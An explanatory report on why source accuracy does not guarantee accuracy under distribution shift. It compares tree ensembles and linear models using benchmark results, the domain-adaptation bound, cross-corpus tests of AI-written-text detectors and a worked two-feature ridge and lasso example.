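# Why Accuracy on the Training Distribution Does Not Guarantee Transfer: Tree Ensembles and Linear Models under Distribution Shift

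## Source accuracy, target accuracy and the gap between them

A supervised machine learning model learns from past examples with known outcomes, and its users then apply it to new cases whose outcomes they do not yet know. Each example pairs features, such as a borrower's income, age and missed payments, with an outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. To judge a model, developers usually set some examples aside at random, train on the rest, and count how often the model predicts the set-aside outcomes correctly. This gives a sound estimate of future performance as long as future cases come from the same population as the examples, but often they do not. For example, a bank may train a model on the last decade's borrowers and use it to lend to this year's, or a hospital may buy a risk score built on another hospital's records. Such a change in population is called a distribution shift.

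The source domain is the population that the training examples come from, and the target domain is the different population to which users apply the model. Source accuracy is performance on held-out data from the source domain, and target accuracy is performance on data from the target domain. Many papers call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. A rank reversal occurs when one model beats another on the source domain but loses to it on the target domain. This report compares regularised linear models with tree ensembles, which can fit complicated patterns that the linear models cannot.

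Plain accuracy misleads when one outcome is rare. In *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting*, Mohammad (2025) gives the example of a card transaction dataset in which 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent, so a classifier that always predicts "no fraud" is right more than 99% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

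### How the models make a prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z), so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. Raising a feature by one unit always changes the total by that feature's weight, whatever the values of the other features.

Training picks the weights that minimise the prediction error on the training examples plus a penalty on large weights. The ridge penalty is a constant, α, times the sum of the squared weights. The scikit-learn manual page *Linear Models* explains that a larger α shrinks the weights more and makes them steadier when features nearly duplicate one another. The lasso penalty uses the weights' absolute values and sets some weights to exactly zero, which is why scikit-learn's *Generalized Linear Models* also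 lists it as a way to select features. Elastic net adds the two penalties together. All three use only source data, so they cannot be used to identify which features will keep the same relationship to the outcome in other data.

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature. A tree for loans might test whether income is below 30,000 and, if so, whether the borrower missed a payment last year. The training procedure chooses each test to separate the outcomes as well as possible. Every case ends up in one final group, called a leaf. If 40 of the 50 training borrowers in a leaf repaid, the tree predicts an 80% chance of repayment for any new borrower who lands there. The prediction is therefore constant within a leaf, jumps at its edges, and stays flat beyond the range of the training data. A tree with enough leaves can nearly memorise its training examples,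 and a small change in those examples can produce a very different tree.

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a different random resample of the training data, considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Averaging tends to cancel errors specific to one tree.

Gradient boosting starts from a constant prediction, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running total, and repeats the process hundreds of times. In *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the widely used XGBoost library, each leaf holds a score and the model sums the scores from all its trees. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function converts this sum into a probability, as in logistic regression. The boosted model sums hundreds of small step functions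 instead of one linear term per feature.

### Why tree ensembles usually lead on ordinary test sets

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tables of real data and summarised the results as Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91%. When each kind of model was tuned and its best versions were combined, the boosting libraries LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost reached 1532, 1489 and 1446, random forests 1201, and linear models 919. These ratings imply that LightGBM should beat the linear model about 97% of the time and a random forest should beat the linear model about 84% of the time. On average, the best model on each table had 31% less error than the linear model and 8% less than LightGBM.

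*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) attributes tree ensembles' accuracy on tabular data partly to their splits on single features, which cope with mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) smoothed out the irregularities in the training outcomes and found that the accuracy of tree ensembles fell markedly while that of neural networks barely changed. This suggests that real tables contain jagged patterns that trees pick up and smoother models miss. They also found that tables contain many uninformative features, which hurt neural networks more than trees. Their comparison was with neural networks, but jagged patterns should be even harder for a linear model to capture, because it cannot represent a threshold or an interaction between features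 unless an analyst adds it by hand.

Tree ensembles do not outperform linear models on every table. In Mohammad's experiments, XGBoost scored 86.7% on a heart-disease table against 81.4% for logistic regression, but on a breast-cancer table, where a straight boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, logistic regression scored 97.0% and a random forest 96.8%. Some benchmarks also leave out tables on which linear models do well. Grinsztajn and colleagues dropped any table where logistic regression came within 5% of both a boosted-tree model and a neural network, because they considered such tables too easy. Kong and colleagues report that TabFM, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, finished ahead of tuned tree ensembles on the TabArena tables, though this does not change how tree ensembles rank against linear models.

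All of this concerns source accuracy. Erickson and colleagues included a dataset only if a random split suited the task, so their ratings do not measure accuracy on a different population.

### Covariate, concept and label shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while their relation to the outcome stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes a spam filter that learns from one group of users and is then used for a new user. People broadly agree on what counts as spam, but each person receives a different mix of mail. Even the best possible filter can lose accuracy if the new user gets more borderline messages, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean the model is at fault.

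Concept shift is a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. Some papers call it a Y|X shift, where X is the features and Y is the outcome. Suppose a model predicts rain from the number of umbrellas on the street. It may do well in London, but in a city where people also carry umbrellas against the sun, the same number of umbrellas indicates a much lower chance of rain. The umbrella count is an unstable feature, meaning it predicts the outcome in the source domain but less well, or in the opposite direction, in the target domain. This instability cannot be detected from source data alone, because the feature does predict the outcome there.

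Label shift is a change in the share of each outcome in the population. Flu is more common in January than in June, though patients with flu have much the same symptoms in both months. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a cough and 20% of the others do. If 10% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 31% chance of having it; if 40% have flu, the chance is 73%. A model trained in June will therefore underestimate the risk in January. Its AUC will stay the same as long as the symptoms within each group do, because AUC compares patients with flu to patients without it and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The kinds of shift overlap, since a change in the share of flu also changes the probability that a coughing patient has it, and real shifts are usually mixtures.

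### The shift gap and the train-test gap

The loss that a model suffers from a change of population is its shift gap:

shift gap = source accuracy − target accuracy

Both terms come from data that the model did not see in training. The train-test gap is a different quantity:

train-test gap = accuracy on the training examples − source accuracy

If a random forest scores 99% on its training examples, 90% on held-out cases from the same hospital and 80% on cases from another hospital, its train-test gap is 9 points and its shift gap is 10. A large train-test gap means that the model has fitted chance patterns in its training sample. Because this gap is measured within one population, it cannot show how the model will perform in another. The term "generalisation gap" makes the two easy to confuse. Mohammad defines it as training accuracy minus test accuracy, and a reader could easily mistake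 the small gaps in that paper (about 2 points for XGBoost on the heart-disease table) for evidence of robustness to new settings.

How the analyst splits the data determines which gap a test measures. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tables, describes two hypothetical analysts with the same card transactions. One searches past records for fraud, so randomly chosen test cases resemble those the model will be used on. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and must test on transactions later than all the training data, because a random split would overstate the performance of models that exploit patterns specific to a particular time. Similarly, a model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's patients in either the training set or the test set.

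Splitting a table by group rather than at random can change how models rank. *Beyond IID* compares the two rankings on two grouped tables and reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.49 on one and 0.60 on the other, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Ignoring ties, this means that about a quarter of all pairs of models swap order on the first table and a fifth on the second. Two tables are a small sample, and *Beyond IID* presents them as examples, but they show that reversals occur in ordinary tabular data.

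### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of accuracy under shift tend to conflate three claims. The largest-gap claim is that the model with the best source accuracy loses the most accuracy on the target domain. The reversal claim is that this model has lower target accuracy than a simpler one. The poor-prediction claim is that, across a set of models, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly.

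A large gap does not imply a reversal. Suppose that for some set of models

target accuracy = 20 + 0.7 × source accuracy

with both in per cent. A linear model at 80 falls to 76, and a tree ensemble at 95 falls to 86.5. The ensemble has lost 8.5 points against 4, more than twice as many, and it is still 10.5 points ahead. For a reversal, its extra gap would have to exceed its original lead of 15 points. The last row of the table shows an ensemble for which it does.

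| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, on the line | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Tree ensemble, on the line | 95 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| Tree ensemble, below the line | 95 | 74 | 21 |

The largest-gap claim is close to a matter of arithmetic. On the line above, the shift gap equals 0.3 × source accuracy − 20, so it rises with source accuracy. The same happens for any slope below 1, because the gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy. We therefore learn very little about trees or linear models as such when the most accurate model has the biggest drop. If models fall on a line, their accuracy ranking reverses on the target only when the slope is negative.

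Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy is a separate question. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports close linear trends between the two for many image classifiers, but also an exception. On slides of breast-cancer tissue, models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital, so source accuracy was nearly useless for choosing among them. That spread alone does not show that simpler models did better. Conversely, if the models lay exactly on a line with a negative slope, the model with higher source accuracy in any pair would have lower target accuracy, yet source accuracy would predict target accuracy perfectly.

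A small shift gap does not by itself make a model a good choice, because a model that performs poorly on the source has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that tosses a coin between two outcomes is right about half the time in every population, so its shift gap is zero. A lasso with a penalty heavy enough to set every weight to zero also has no gap in AUC, because it gives all cases the same score and has an AUC of 0.5 everywhere. The same is true of the train-test gap. On Mohammad's heart-disease table, logistic regression had a gap of 1.2 points and XGBoost one of 2.1, but XGBoost's held-out accuracy was 5.3 points higher.

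Choosing the top scorer can also create an apparent gap without any distribution shift. Suppose 20 models all have a true source accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on 400 held-out cases. Chance typically moves each score by about 2 points. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would be about 83.7% on average. On fresh data from the same distribution, that model would score about 80%, an apparent gap of 3.7 points. In practice the inflation is smaller, since models scored on the same cases share many errors, but it grows with the number of versions tried. Because it affects the top scorer in particular, it also lends false support to the largest-gap claim. A boosting library has far more settings to tune than a ridge regression, so an unrestricted search is likely to inflate the boosted trees' score more.

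The remedy is to choose a model's settings on one set of data and report its score on another. Grinsztajn and colleagues choose each model's settings on a validation set and score the result on a separate test set. Erickson and colleagues repeat the process over many splits. They use an inner round of cross-validation (training on all but one part of the data and scoring on that part, for each part in turn) to choose the settings, and an outer round to score the result. Noise in the inner round can harm both the choice of settings and the reported score. *Beyond IID* found that repeating the inner round with fresh splits consistently improved test results on tables with fewer than 500 training examples.

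### What the domain-adaptation bound guarantees

The classical theoretical result on this subject is an upper limit on target error, where error is 1 minus accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues proved it for problems with two possible outcomes. Let H be the class of models from which the training procedure chooses, for instance all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Then for every model h in H,

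target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures the difference between the two domains using pairs of models in H. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases, and ½d is the largest difference between those shares over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve. When d is estimated from samples, the bound holds with high probability and includes a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

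The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target cases on which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that share exceeds their disagreement on source cases by at most ½d. Their disagreement on source cases is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Low source error is therefore guaranteed to carry over only if the domains are similar and some model in the class does well on both. Analysts can estimate d from the features alone, but estimating λ requires target outcomes. Under strong concept shift, λ may be large, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that training on the source domain alone then offers no hope of a good target model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that even zero divergence between the feature distributions may not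 be enough for successful transfer.

The bound also does not rank models by target error. Within one class, ½d and λ are the same for every h, so the model with the lowest source error always has the lowest ceiling on target error, but its actual target error may not be the lowest. If ½d + λ is 20 percentage points, a model with 5% source error has a ceiling of 25%, and a model with 20% source error has a ceiling of 40%. Their actual target errors could be 24% and 21%, which are within both limits but make the second model better on the target. Miller and colleagues make the same criticism of such bounds in general, noting that the bounds limit how far target accuracy can differ from source accuracy but do not prescribe a trend within those limits.

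Comparing trees with linear models adds a further difficulty, because d and λ both depend on H. Enlarging H can never lower d, because it adds pairs of models that might disagree, and can never raise λ, because it adds candidates for h*. A flexible class such as tree ensembles will therefore tend to have a larger d and a smaller λ than linear models, and the theory does not determine which difference is greater.

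## Detectors of AI-written text tested on another corpus

A detector of AI-written text classifies a passage as written by a person or by a language model. Universities use such detectors to look for cheating, so a false alarm can lead them to accuse a student who wrote an essay unaided. Many detectors score almost perfectly on held-out text from their own training corpus but much worse on text from elsewhere. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports such drops in performance when the prompt, language model or dataset changes, and finds that they correlate with changes in a range of linguistic measures.

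Some detectors are neural networks that read the raw text. Others compute numeric features of each text, such as its word count and average sentence length, and pass them to a tabular model. Researchers can train a tree ensemble and a linear model on the same features and compare how much accuracy each loses on a new corpus.

### Four classifiers and two corpora

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with two corpora from 2025 detection competitions. The PAN CLEF corpus has 23,707 training texts, a mixture of essays, news and fiction. Much of its human writing comes from published fiction and from authors instructed to disguise their style. The COLING corpus has 610,767 English training texts, with human writing from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow and scientific papers. Human texts average 695 words in PAN CLEF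 and 260 in COLING. Human and AI writing also differ more in PAN CLEF. Human texts there average 14.1 grammatical mistakes and AI texts 6.4, compared with 5.3 and 4.5 in COLING.

The researchers computed 38 features for each text, covering length, vocabulary, grammar, readability and style. For each corpus, they repeatedly dropped the feature that contributed least to an XGBoost model until 30 remained. They then trained logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side.

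The measure is F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are AI-written) and recall (the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags). A negative gap in the last column of the table means that the model did better on the other corpus than on its own.

| Training corpus | Model | F1 on PAN CLEF | F1 on COLING | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
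| PAN CLEF | Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 20.75 |
| PAN CLEF | XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 29.71 |
| PAN CLEF | Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 20.96 |
| PAN CLEF | Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 18.95 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 78.05 | 76.79 | −1.26 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 78.56 | 78.53 | −0.03 |
| COLING | Random forest | 79.95 | 80.25 | 0.30 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 82.84 | 75.50 | −7.34 |

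Of the models trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING, XGBoost lost the most accuracy. It led logistic regression by 1.5 points on PAN CLEF but trailed it by 9.3 on COLING. The random forest also fell behind logistic regression on COLING, though it had led by only 0.3 points on PAN CLEF. The support vector machine was the most accurate model on both corpora, with a lead of 0.06 points over logistic regression on COLING.

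That result depends on a very narrow lead on the source corpus. The support vector machine made 18 fewer errors than XGBoost on 3,589 test texts, and the difference between them over ten rounds of cross-validation was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). An analyst choosing by source score could easily have picked XGBoost, which scored 9.4 points lower on COLING.

When the models were trained on COLING instead, logistic regression scored lowest on COLING but highest on PAN CLEF, where it beat the random forest, the best model on COLING, by 2.9 points. Despite this reversal, no model lost more than 0.3 points in moving from COLING to PAN CLEF. In both directions of transfer, three of the six pairs of models swapped order, which gives a Kendall's tau of zero, but four models are too few to say much about how well source scores predict target scores in general.

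Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that tree ensembles score highest on the corpus they were trained on but overfit it, and that linear models transfer more reliably. Logistic regression did beat both tree ensembles on the target corpus in each direction. The support vector machine results are harder to interpret because this type of model can draw either a straight or a curved boundary. The researchers group it with the linear models, but their tables label it SVC, the name of a scikit-learn class that draws a curved boundary by default, and they do not specify which version they used. A curved boundary would help explain its 1.9-point lead over logistic regression on PAN CLEF. If the boundary was curved, logistic regression is the only linear model that supports their conclusion about transfer.

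Feature selection is another complication, because the researchers chose the features with XGBoost, using only the source corpus. This may have favoured XGBoost on that corpus, and it selected for features that predicted well there, whether or not they were stable. Choosing features with logistic regression might have produced different gaps.

### What a detector scores by flagging everything

AI-written texts make up about 64% of the PAN CLEF test set and 63% of the COLING one. A detector that flagged every text would therefore have perfect recall and an F1 of 78.4 on PAN CLEF and 77.1 on COLING. All four models trained on PAN CLEF scored below 77.1 on COLING, as did two of the four models trained on COLING itself.

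The models trained on COLING therefore had little performance to lose, which helps explain the small gaps in the lower half of the table. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry, which may both be true. COLING's greater variety may teach models more general patterns, or COLING may be the harder corpus. The low scores on COLING support the second explanation. PAN CLEF also looks easier to classify from its features. In both corpora, human texts have more grammatical mistakes and are easier to read than AI texts, but the differences are much larger in PAN CLEF, so a model that learned these cues from COLING could do better on PAN CLEF than on COLING.

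A detector can have some skill and still score a lower F1 than one that flags every text, because F1 does not count human texts correctly left unflagged. For example, if a detector flags 60% of the AI texts in COLING and 20% of the human ones, its F1 is about 70, below the 77 for flagging everything, but it labels 67% of texts correctly, compared with 63% for flagging everything. XGBoost's 67.23 and logistic regression's 76.53 may therefore partly reflect how readily each model flags a text, since a detector can get close to 77 by flagging almost everything.

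The errors of the strongest COLING model show how large this effect can be. On 10,000 texts, it missed only 139 of the 6,280 written by AI, but it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 written by people, a false positive rate of 74%. Its F1 was 81 and its accuracy was 71%, only eight points better than flagging every text. The false positive rate matters far more than the F1 to a student accused of cheating.

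### Cues that belong to one corpus

To find out what the detectors relied on, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features. Each feature's contribution is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. The most influential features differed markedly between the two corpora. On COLING, the top two were the number of paragraphs and how much a standard compression program could shrink the text.

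The paragraph count reflects formatting at least as much as authorship. The AI texts that the COLING model correctly identified had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly identified had a median of 17. These medians are partly circular, since a model that associates many paragraphs with human writing will tend to label such texts as human. Still, they show how a student could be wrongly flagged for submitting a single block of prose.

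The corpus averages suggest two ways such cues can fail. One is that a feature's overall level can change between corpora. People use more paragraphs than language models in both corpora, but the averages are 26 for people and 18 for models in PAN CLEF, and 7 and 4 in COLING. A tree that learned on PAN CLEF to treat texts with fewer than 22 paragraphs as AI-written would misjudge the average human-written COLING text. A linear model would have a similar problem, because low paragraph counts would raise the AI score of nearly every COLING text. In both cases the feature may still help to rank texts, but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

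Some features also change direction between corpora. In PAN CLEF, people use more discourse markers (words such as "however") than language models do, with averages of 0.66 and 0.51 per text. In COLING they use fewer, with averages of 0.38 and 0.55. The ratio of distinct words to total words is higher for AI texts in PAN CLEF but higher for human texts in COLING. A model that relies on these unstable features in one corpus will count them as evidence for the wrong class in the other. But the differences in the averages are often small, and the SHAP comparison between corpora used XGBoost models, so it doesn't explain why logistic regression transferred better.

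Some cues hold up across many settings. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) trained logistic regression on 14 features of text from eight language models in five domains. Lexical diversity (the ratio of distinct to total words) ranked among the five most important features in 13 of 14 conditions, and word entropy (how evenly a text spreads its vocabulary) did so in 12. AI texts scored higher on both. When the researchers left out one language model or one domain at a time, ten of the 14 features kept the same sign in every run.

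That is an easier test than moving to a new corpus, because the runs shared most of their training text. Even the distinct-word ratio reversed direction in COLING. COLING takes its human writing from many of the same kinds of site that Shan and colleagues used, so the reversal may be due to differences in the language models, the prompts or the lengths of the texts. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words repeat.

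### A benchmark in which XGBoost transfers best

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, reached a very different ranking. Their HC3 corpus pairs human and ChatGPT answers to 23,363 questions. Their ELI5 corpus pairs human answers with answers from the model Mistral-7B to 15,000 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers matched human and AI answers to within 20% in length so that a detector could not succeed merely by counting words.

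The classifiers were tested with two sets of features. The smaller had 22, including sentence length, punctuation and repeated phrases. The larger had more than 60, adding readability scores, grammatical measures, stock AI phrases and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text, so predictable prose has a low value. The table gives each classifier's AUC, with the training corpus listed first.

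| Features | Model | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Logistic regression | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.845 | 0.743 |
| 22 | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| 22 | Support vector machine (curved) | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.792 | 0.599 |
| 60+ | Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.945 | 0.735 |
| 60+ | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.993 | 0.885 |
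| 60+ | XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |

On the larger feature set, XGBoost came first in every column, and both tree ensembles transferred far better than logistic regression. On the smaller set, a random forest trained on ELI5 beat logistic regression by 0.117 on ELI5 but trailed it by 0.109 on HC3. When trained on HC3, it beat logistic regression on both corpora. The support vector machine, the best model on PAN CLEF, came last of the three models in all four conditions here.

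The two studies differ in the shift they test as well as in their features. About 69% of the question pairs in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the move between them is largely a change of language model, with a smaller change of subject. The move from PAN CLEF to COLING also changes the genre, length and formatting of the texts. A tree ensemble that exploits such properties of its training corpus can therefore lose more accuracy in that move.

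### Whether the features or the classifier decided the outcome

For models trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3, expanding the feature set raised the random forest's AUC from 0.634 to 0.885, while logistic regression's fell from 0.743 to 0.735. For models trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, the forest's AUC rose by 0.073 and logistic regression's fell by 0.068. These results suggest that the gain came from combining the extra features with a tree ensemble. The forest with the larger feature set also had 300 trees instead of 100 and could grow slightly deeper, but those changes alone are unlikely to account for a gain of 0.25.

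Baidya and colleagues credit XGBoost's transfer to one of the new features, the variation in perplexity from sentence to sentence. Language models tend to write evenly predictable prose, while people mix predictable sentences with surprising ones. The researchers added all the new features at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this one. A separate experiment suggests that perplexity transfers well. They scored each text by its overall perplexity under GPT-2 Small, an older language model, with no training on either corpus. This gave an AUC of 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5, compared with 0.904 and 0.863 after transfer for XGBoost, which used more than 60 features, several of them based on perplexity.

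Logistic regression had the same perplexity features but gained nothing from them on the target corpus, possibly because a few texts have enormous perplexities. These outliers stretch the feature's range and make the differences among ordinary texts relatively small. A tree's splits depend only on the order of the values, so outliers do not affect them in this way. Taking the logarithm of perplexity might have given logistic regression much of the same benefit, but the comparison does not test this.

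Which model does best also depends on the metric. On HC3, the random forest trained on ELI5 with the larger feature set had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.885 against 0.735) but slightly lower accuracy (65.9% against 66.5%). The forest ranked the texts much better, but its average score for an AI text was 0.44, just under the 0.5 needed to flag it, so it missed many of them. XGBoost also no longer leads every comparison when accuracy is the measure. Among models trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, the random forest's accuracy was 75.2% and XGBoost's was 72.5%. XGBoost's collapse from PAN CLEF to COLING could similarly reflect a poorly placed cut-off as well as poor ranking, and a few labelled texts from the new corpus might be enough to correct the cut-off.

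Baidya and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's content. This time both classifiers had the same inputs, and only the language model that wrote the AI texts changed. A random forest trained on text from the small model TinyLlama had an AUC of 1.000 on that model's text and 0.812 on text from Llama 3.1. A support vector machine with a curved boundary scored 0.976 and 0.844. The support vector machine did better than the forest on the Llama 3.1 text, but it is also a flexible model, so the result gives little reason to think that linear models transfer better.

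Detectors with almost identical source scores can transfer very differently. Trained and tested on HC3, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.9996, a small neural network that looks for short word sequences reached 0.9995, and RoBERTa, a larger network pretrained on a great deal of other text, reached 0.9994. On ELI5, their AUCs were 0.863, 0.830 and 0.974 respectively. RoBERTa had the lowest HC3 score of the three, so choosing by that score would have missed the detector that transferred best.

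## A worked example: a feature that stops predicting

When a text detector is applied to another corpus, many features change at once, so it is hard to tell which change lowers accuracy. An artificial example with two features isolates one cause, an unstable feature.

*Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) recounts a case from Dean Pomerleau, who trained neural networks to steer vehicles. One network learned to follow a dirt road in one direction but swerved erratically when driving back. It had based most of its predictions on a ditch, which was always on the right during training and on the left after the vehicle turned round. The edges of the road were visible in both directions, but the network had learned little about them because the ditch was such a strong cue.

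### Four rules for two features

Suppose the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature averages 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones in both domains. The unstable feature averages 2 and −2 in the source domain, but 0 for all cases in the target domain. Each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The signal-to-noise ratio, the distance of the averages from zero divided by the noise's standard deviation, is therefore 1 for the stable feature in both domains. For the unstable feature, it is 2 in the source and 0 in the target.

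A linear rule multiplies the stable feature by a weight a and the unstable one by a weight b, and predicts +1 if the total is above zero. For a positive source case, the total has mean a + 2b and standard deviation √(a² + b²). Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. Then

source accuracy = Φ((a + 2b) / √(a² + b²))

target accuracy = Φ(a / √(a² + b²))

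Negative cases give the same result by symmetry. In the target domain, the unstable feature adds nothing to the numerator, but its noise still adds b² under the square root.

| Rule | Weights (stable, unstable) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the source | 1, 2 | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Equal weights | 1, 1 | 98.3% | 76.0% |
| One tree split, on the unstable feature | 0, 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
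| Stable feature alone | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On the target, the best source rule scores 8.7 points below equal weights and 16.8 points below the stable feature alone, so the reversal claim holds here. The largest-gap claim fails because the single split drops 47.7 points from source to target, while the best source rule drops only about 31.

No model can exceed 98.7% accuracy on the source. The log-odds of a positive outcome there are exactly 2 × the stable feature + 4 × the unstable one, the form logistic regression assumes. With enough data and no penalty, logistic regression learns those weights. A large tree ensemble with enough data approximates the same boundary with a staircase of splits, so it also ends up near 98.7% on the source and 67.3% on the target. Both models lose accuracy on the target because they rely on the unstable feature, and the unpenalised linear model relies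 on it just as much as an accurate tree ensemble does.

How far the feature weakens also matters. If its ratio falls only from 2 to 1, the best source rule still scores 91.0% on the target, compared with 92.1% for equal weights and 84.1% for the stable feature alone. Equal weights beat the best source rule once the ratio drops below 1.39, and the stable feature alone beats it below 0.62. If the feature reverses direction, as the ditch did, and its ratio becomes −2, the best source rule is right only 9.0% of the time and equal weights 24.0%.

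### What a penalty does to the weights

Ridge regression shrinks large weights, but this may not prevent over-reliance on one feature. Analysts usually scale every feature to unit variance before fitting the model. In the source, the stable feature has a variance of 2 (1 from noise and 1 from the difference between the outcomes), and the unstable feature has a variance of 5. After scaling, the stable feature's correlation with the outcome is 1/√2 = 0.707, the unstable feature's is 2/√5 = 0.894, and the correlation between the two features is 2/√10 = 0.632.

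Let λ be the constant in the ridge penalty when training minimises the average squared error. (The α in scikit-learn, which adds up the squared errors instead, is λ times the number of examples.) The weights w₁ and w₂ on the scaled features satisfy

(1 + λ)w₁ + 0.632w₂ = 0.707

0.632w₁ + (1 + λ)w₂ = 0.894

With λ = 1, the solution is w₁ = 0.236 and w₂ = 0.373. Dividing by √2 and √5 to return to the original units gives 0.167 for both, which is the equal-weight rule. In general, the weights in the original units are in the ratio

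stable : unstable = (1 + 5λ) : (2 + 4λ)

The ratio of the weights is 1 : 2 without a penalty, 1 : 1 at λ = 1, and approaches 5 : 4 as λ grows. The weights shrink towards zero, but the predicted class depends only on their ratio. Even as λ grows without limit, accuracy therefore approaches only 97.9% on the source and 78.3% on the target, well short of what the stable feature achieves alone.

If we swap the two ratios, the stable feature has a ratio of 2 everywhere, and the unstable one has a ratio of 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Source accuracy is the same as before for every penalty, but target accuracy moves in the opposite direction.

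| Ridge penalty λ | Source accuracy, both versions | Target accuracy, unstable feature stronger | Target accuracy, stable feature stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 0 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 92.1% |
| Unlimited | 97.9% | 78.3% | 89.4% |

The penalty adds 8.7 points in the first version but subtracts 4.2 in the second. It moves weight from the stronger feature to the weaker one, which helps only if the stronger feature stops predicting. The source data are the same in both versions except for the feature names, so you can't tell from them which feature will stop predicting.

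The redistribution also depends on feature scaling. If the analyst leaves both features in units of their noise, the ridge weights stay in a 1:2 ratio for every λ, and target accuracy in the first version stays at 67.3%.

The lasso moves weight the other way. If training minimises half the average squared error plus the penalty, a λ between 0.385 and 0.894 sets the weaker feature's weight to zero and keeps the stronger feature. The lasso therefore discards the stable feature in the first version and scores 50% on the target, but discards the unstable feature in the second and scores 97.7%.

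### When the best penalty is smaller, or negative

The first row of the table has a negative penalty, which rewards large weights. At λ = −0.2, this penalty happens to remove the weaker feature entirely. Removing it gives the best possible result on the target when the weaker feature is the unstable one, but the worst of the four results when it is the stable one.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when such penalties are optimal in general. They measured squared error and let the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative if the source and target populations are the same or differ only by covariate shift. Under concept shift, however, it can be negative even with fewer features than examples, provided that the noise is low and the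 target relation is suitably aligned with the source relation. In one of their examples, the target weights are exactly twice the source weights, so a model fitted to the source makes predictions that are too close to zero. Shrinking its weights makes this error worse, and a negative penalty partly corrects it. Classification accuracy would not be affected in this example, because doubling every weight leaves the predicted class unchanged.

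Covariate shift alone can make the best penalty negative when there are more features than examples. In that setting, the examples cannot determine all the weights, so ridge regression shrinks its predictions even at λ = 0, and a negative penalty removes some of that shrinkage. Patil and colleagues saw this in a regression on images of handwritten digits. The best penalty fell from 1.03 to 0.48 when they removed the digit 4 from the test images, to 0.00 when they removed 3 and 4, and to −0.48 when they removed 2, 3 and 4.

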